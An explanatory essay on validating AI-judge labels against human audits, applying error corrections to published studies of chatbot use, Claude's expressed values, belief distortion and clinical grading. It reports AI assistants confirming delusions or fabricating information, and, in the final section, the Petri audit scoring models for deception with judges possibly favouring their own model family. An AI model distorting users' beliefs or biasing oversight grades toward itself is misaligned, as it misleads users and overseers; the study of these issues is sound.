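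Updating the judge in the middle of a study is especially harmful. If the old version grades model A and the new one grades model B, any difference between the versions looks like a difference between A and B. A fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 would be enough to produce the false gap in the running example. One version should therefore grade everything in a comparison, even if that means regrading earlier responses. A judge with downloadable weights makes this easier because the researcher can keep a copy.

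Switching to a new judge doesn't require new human labels if the responses stay the same, because the gold labels describe the responses. At almost no cost, the researcher can run the new judge on the audited items, measure its errors and redo the correction, provided nobody used those items to tune the new judge's prompt. Regrading a fixed set of old responses at regular intervals will also reveal unannounced updates to the judge, since any change in the grades beyond the usual run-to-run variation must come from the judge.

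An unchanged judge can also become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) defines *judge drift* as a loss of agreement with human standards when the material being graded changes, for instance because users start asking different questions. Regrading old responses can't detect this, because the judge still grades them as accurately as before. To detect it, people have to label a random sample of the new responses.

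## How published large-scale studies have checked their AI grades

Chatbot companies store far more conversations than anyone could read, so they use models to label them. The resulting studies are among the best public evidence on how people use AI, but human reviewers checked only a small sample of the labels.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had GPT-5-mini sort about 1.1 million messages by purpose and topic. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had Claude list the values it expressed to users and classify how it responded to theirs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched Claude conversations for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five AI judges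 by comparing their grades with those of six clinicians on answers to Rwandan health workers' questions.

| | Chatterji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled | About 1.1 million messages | 308,210 conversations | 1,499,397 conversations | About 3,000 responses |
| A headline result | Non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% in a year | Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations | 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs | The best judge matched clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria |
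| Human audit | 149 public messages to another chatbot, three annotators | 80 to 90 conversations that users sent as feedback, six reviewers | 50 feedback conversations, one labeller, extra severe cases | Six clinicians |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.83 for work, 0.56 for topic, 0.14 for satisfaction | 98.8% for Claude's values, 90.0% for its response to the user's | 74% exact, 96% within one level of four | Average kappa 0.22 between judge and clinician, 0.32 between clinicians |
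| Errors by subgroup | No | No | No | By criterion and language |
| Estimates corrected | No | No | No | Not applicable |

The three usage studies have very small sampling errors. For the 0.076% rate, a standard interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%, but this doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

### Privacy and the choice of audit data

The studies chose their audit items largely for privacy reasons. Chatterji and colleagues had software strip personal details from the messages before GPT-5-mini labelled them, and nobody on the team read what users had written. To check the labels, they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share. The two Anthropic teams also kept people from reading the conversations in their main samples, so their reviewers instead read conversations that users had submitted with feedback.

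This protects users but rules out PPI and DSL, which need a random audit of the data under study. Sharma and colleagues warn that feedback data may contain more problematic conversations than ordinary traffic, and their audit covered only English.

Privacy doesn't explain every gap in checking. Sharma and colleagues also applied their judge to more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that potentially distorting conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Their labeller had already read conversations of this kind, so a random audit of each quarter may have been feasible. The same judge graded every month, so a change of judge didn't cause the rise. But its false-alarm rate may have changed as users and models changed, so we can't tell from the published audit how much of the rise is real. The researchers don't attribute it to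 any single cause.

Some companies have let people read a limited set of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which people checked 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random.

### What the agreement figures measure

Huang and colleagues' reviewers checked the judge's labels instead of labeling conversations from scratch. They read the judge's list of values and its reasoning, considered which values they would have named, and decided whether the list covered those values. They accepted 98.8% of the lists, which corresponds to 79 out of 80.

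This shows the lists were reasonable, but it doesn't validate the percentages. The judge named "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations. An assistant is helpful in most conversations, so a reviewer might well accept a list with or without that word. Two judges could therefore report very different rates and both pass the review. The researchers also didn't measure whether the reviewers agreed.

Chatterji and colleagues had annotators assign their own labels, and kept the 149 test messages separate from the 46 used to develop the prompts. However, the judge was given up to ten earlier messages as context, while the annotators were given a one-sentence summary written by a model. The summary described what the user wanted, which is close to what the annotators had to decide, so it may have biased their labels toward a model's interpretation.

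The judge's kappa of 0.83 on whether messages were work-related isn't directly comparable to the annotators' average of 0.66 with one another, because the judge was compared with the annotators' most common answer, which removes many individual mistakes. If half the messages were about work and the annotators' mistakes were independent, a fourth annotator no better than the other three would have a kappa of about 0.77 with their most common answer.

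In Sharma and colleagues' study, a labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, each running from "none" to "severe", for 350 ratings in total. The AI judge's rating was within one level of the labeller's 96% of the time. That measure counts it as agreement when the judge chose "severe" and the labeller chose "moderate", although the headline rate depends on telling the two apart.

A smaller study, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), checked its AI grades by subgroup. It used a model to classify 3,171 messages to AI systems as collaborative or directive, and three people labelled 100 of them. The model's kappa was 0.20 for messages about generating images, 0.22 for inventing acronyms and 0.40 for writing outreach messages. With about 33 messages per task, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so the differences between tasks may be due to chance. All three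 are low enough to cast doubt on the labels.

### Is severe distortion rarer than one in a thousand?

Sharma and colleagues rate a conversation as having severe potential for distorting beliefs when, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusions or supplies fabricated information. They report this in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. The following check uses their figures but is not in their paper.

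A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233. If Opus wrongly marked 1% of those as severe, these errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140 severe cases. To rule out a false-alarm rate that high, a labeller would have to read about 290 random non-severe conversations from the graded group and find no false alarms. The researchers audited 50 conversations and deliberately included extra severe ones.

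Misses push the rate the other way. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screener dropped about 12% of those that the full judge rated moderate or severe. That test compared one model with another, so it can't count cases that both missed. The true rate depends on both kinds of error:

true rate = 0.076% × share of severe labels that are correct / share of severe conversations caught

| Severe labels that are correct | Severe conversations caught | True rate |
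|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 0.086% |
| 75% | 66% | 0.086% |
| 25% | 88% | 0.022% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.171% |

These error rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimate could change. The published audit can't rule out any of the four rows. If every severe label is correct, the true rate exceeds one in a thousand once the two models together miss more than 24% of severe cases. The paper gives an illustrative figure of 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In these scenarios, that figure could be anywhere from 22,000 to 171,000.

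A weaker claim, that severe cases make up less than 1% of conversations, is much safer, because it would be false only if the models missed more than 92% of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as definitive.

The researchers are less cautious about conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. The judge flagged 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,000, as fitting this description, but they had checked its prompt on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many of them when they searched for those examples. A judge that flags so few conversations must have a low false-alarm rate, but most of its flags can still be wrong, so the reported rate is a lower bound, as they suggest, only if the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

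The comparison between subjects is more reliable. The judge rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, against less than 1% in software development. At least part of that gap is very likely real, because a coding question seldom gives an AI much chance to distort someone's beliefs or values. For wrong flags to explain the whole gap, their rate would have to be at least 7 percentage points higher in the relationship conversations, which is possible because those conversations probably include many borderline cases.

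The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with distortion potential, and better grading wouldn't settle this finding. For distorted beliefs, the highest rating under the rubric is only for users who rarely push back, and pushback counts toward a lower rating. Users who argue with an AI are probably less likely to approve of its answers, so leaving many of them out of the flagged group would raise that group's approval rate, even if a human had applied the rubric perfectly.

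### Did ChatGPT use shift away from work?

Chatterji and colleagues' best-supported trend is the rise in non-work messages from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Their paper doesn't test how much labelling error the trend could survive, but the published kappa allows a rough calculation:

share of labels that differ = (1 − kappa) × (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If half the messages are about work, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.83 means the judge and the annotators differed on (1 − 0.83) × 0.5, or 8.5%, of messages. At 0.72, the lower end of kappa's 95% interval, they would have differed on 14%. Both percentages would usually be smaller with a different mix of messages.

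Suppose first that the judge made errors at the same rates in both years, with equal sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is then about the same as kappa, and the Rogan–Gladen correction makes the rise larger. In the worst case, every error in 2024 hid a non-work message and every error in 2025 invented one:

| Assumption | June 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53% | 73% | +20 points |
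| Same error rates, kappa 0.83 | 54% | 78% | +24 points |
| Same error rates, kappa 0.72 | 54% | 82% | +28 points |
| Worst case, kappa 0.83 | 61.5% | 64.5% | +3 points |
| Worst case, kappa 0.72 | 67% | 59% | −8 points |

The trend reverses only in the last row, which requires both an unlucky audit and a complete change in the direction of the errors. Chatterji and colleagues found little systematic bias, so no plausible error of the size they measured would reverse the trend, although WildChat's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

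The number of work messages also grew, from an estimated 213 million a day to 716 million. The judge classified 27% of the June 2025 messages as work-related, and the true share would have to be 8% or lower for work use not to have grown.

The 73% figure is less certain. People often disagreed about whether a message was related to work, so the figure depends partly on how one counts borderline cases.

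### Topics, companionship and satisfaction

The topic labels are weaker. If topics were about as varied in the audit as in ChatGPT use overall, a kappa of 0.56 means the judge and the annotators chose different topics for roughly a third of the messages.

Many of those mismatches were between "seeking information" and "practical guidance". Confusing the two doesn't change the finding that they and writing together make up about 77% of conversations, but it does affect their ranking. Practical guidance came first at about 29%, with writing and seeking information at 24% each by mid-2025. The judge used "practical guidance" more often than people did and "seeking information" less often, so seeking information could easily be the most common topic instead.

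The direction of the errors can also support a finding. The judge classified 49% of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice) and 40% as "doing" (requesting that ChatGPT do a task). It chose "doing" somewhat more often than people did, so correcting the labels would probably widen the lead of "asking", as Chatterji and colleagues argue.

They also report that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, in contrast to an earlier claim that therapy and companionship were the main use of generative AI. The 1.9% may be too low, because the judge under-counted self-expression, the wider category that includes these messages. At that rate, 149 messages would contain about three examples, too few to measure how many the judge misses. But the judge would have to miss at least 81% of them for the true share to be 10%, so the claim that this use is a small minority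 looks safe.

For user satisfaction, the judge's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.14, which makes its labels nearly useless for single messages. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.20. Chatterji and colleagues therefore compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks from users. The judge labelled interactions good about 9.5 times as often as bad after a thumbs-up, but good and bad about equally often after a thumbs-down.

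Excluding the "unknown" labels, the rates are 90% good and 50% good, a difference of 40 points. If these rates held for all messages, a real difference of 10 points in satisfaction would appear as 4. The labels therefore contain some information about groups of messages, and the researchers could establish this without reading any messages. The labels alone don't establish that users are more satisfied when asking than when doing, because the judge may read satisfaction differently in the two kinds of message. Direct user feedback is better evidence, and it also suggested that users are more satisfied when asking.

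### How often Claude resists its users

Huang and colleagues' AI judge labelled Claude as supporting the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisting them in 5.4%. Reviewers rejected 10% of these labels, and the interval for that rate extends to 16.7%. One wrong label can change the gap by at most two conversations, so an error rate of 16.7% could shrink the 37-point gap by at most 33 points, leaving support more common. The real error rate may be higher, because people who check a proposed label tend to accept it, but to erase the gap it would have to exceed 18%, with every mistake favouring support.

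The 3.0% rate of strong resistance is much harder to check, because a random sample of 80 conversations would contain only two or three such cases. The reviewers also noticed that the judge reported strong support too often when a user asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post. The 28.2% figure for strong support is therefore probably too high, but the audit is too small to show by how much.

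Huang and colleagues used Claude to grade Claude partly to protect privacy. They acknowledge that Claude might be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, but suggest it might also recognise its own principles more accurately than another model would.

### When clinicians and judges rate the same answers

Williams and colleagues had enough clinician ratings to identify the criteria on which AI judges were inaccurate. They counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, so the choice of judge could determine whether a health chatbot looked good enough to use.

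When several judges were weighted to match the clinicians, their combined scores were equivalent to the clinicians' on five criteria, up from one with a simple average of all five judges. No combination worked for demographic bias, where nearly every judge gave nearly every response a perfect score. The clinicians did find biased responses, and a correction would have to rely entirely on their ratings.

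The judges' errors also varied with language and response length. MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, in opposite directions. These shifts would distort a comparison between the two languages. Gemini and Claude favoured longer responses much more than the clinicians did, while GPT-5 favoured them about as much as the clinicians did.

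The clinicians are an imperfect standard because they strongly preferred answers written by other clinicians, which could reflect either bias or real quality. The judges received simple prompts without local clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues say better prompts might narrow the gap. They contrast their result with HealthBench, in which OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench used yes-or-no requirements written for each case, which may be easier to grade consistently than general criteria on a five-point scale.

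Cost is the main argument for using AI judges here. A clinician's rating cost $9.17 per response, while the most expensive judge cost about $0.12. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates that having experts check one question per Rwandan community health worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' price. Checking everything is therefore too expensive, but an audit is still affordable. At the full price, 300 ratings in each of the two languages would cost about $5,500 in total.

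### Scores from an automated alignment audit

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one model plays out a risky scenario with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The pilot tested 14 models on 111 scenarios and produced 2,775 sets of scores per model. Anthropic says it has used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

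Anthropic advises against reading the scores as absolute rates, because many of the scenarios aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. It considers comparisons between models generally informative, although there were slight signs in the pilot that some judges favoured their own model family.

Averaging over five judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two of the judges were from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If each judge lowered its own family's deception score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average would fall by 0.02 for Anthropic and OpenAI models, by 0.01 for Google's, and not at all for Grok 4 or Kimi K2. The near-tie for first place between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would not change, but their lead over the other companies' models would be slightly too large.

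The judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned against the rubric's instructions, apparently because something else in it seemed worth reporting. Adding categories such as "disappointing behaviour" sometimes reduced these mistakes. Anthropic recommends that users adapt the rubric to their own purpose and calibrate the judge on a small set of human-reviewed transcripts before running it at scale.
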